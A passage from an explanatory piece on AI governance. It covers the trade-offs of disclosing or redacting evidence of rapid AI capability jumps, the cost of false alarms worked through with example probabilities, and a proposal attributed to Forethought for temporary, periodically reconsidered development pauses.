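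Companies also have good reason to keep some information secret. If the evidence that Anthropic redacted could help other developers speed up, publishing it might make a jump happen sooner. Confidential reports to an auditor avoid most of that risk, but the public still has to rely on the auditor's judgement. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that reporting to a government carries another risk, because officials could use poorly designed powers to slow every company except a favoured one.

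False alarms matter most when the response is expensive. In the example at the start, a sign raised the chance of a jump to 31%. Acting on that sign is worthwhile if, in a real jump, the action would prevent harm worth more than about three times its cost. Someone who thinks jumps are rarer might put the chance at only 4% after the same sign, and the harm prevented would then have to be more than 25 times the cost. An extra round of tests could easily meet either standard, but a long pause might not.

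Forethought's note allows for this by making the first pause temporary. If an AI model passes the research test but the company doubts that the model would speed up progress much, a few employees could use it in a randomised trial while development is paused. If the company then decided to resume, it would reconsider that decision every month for six months and set a harder test that would pause development again if a model passed it.
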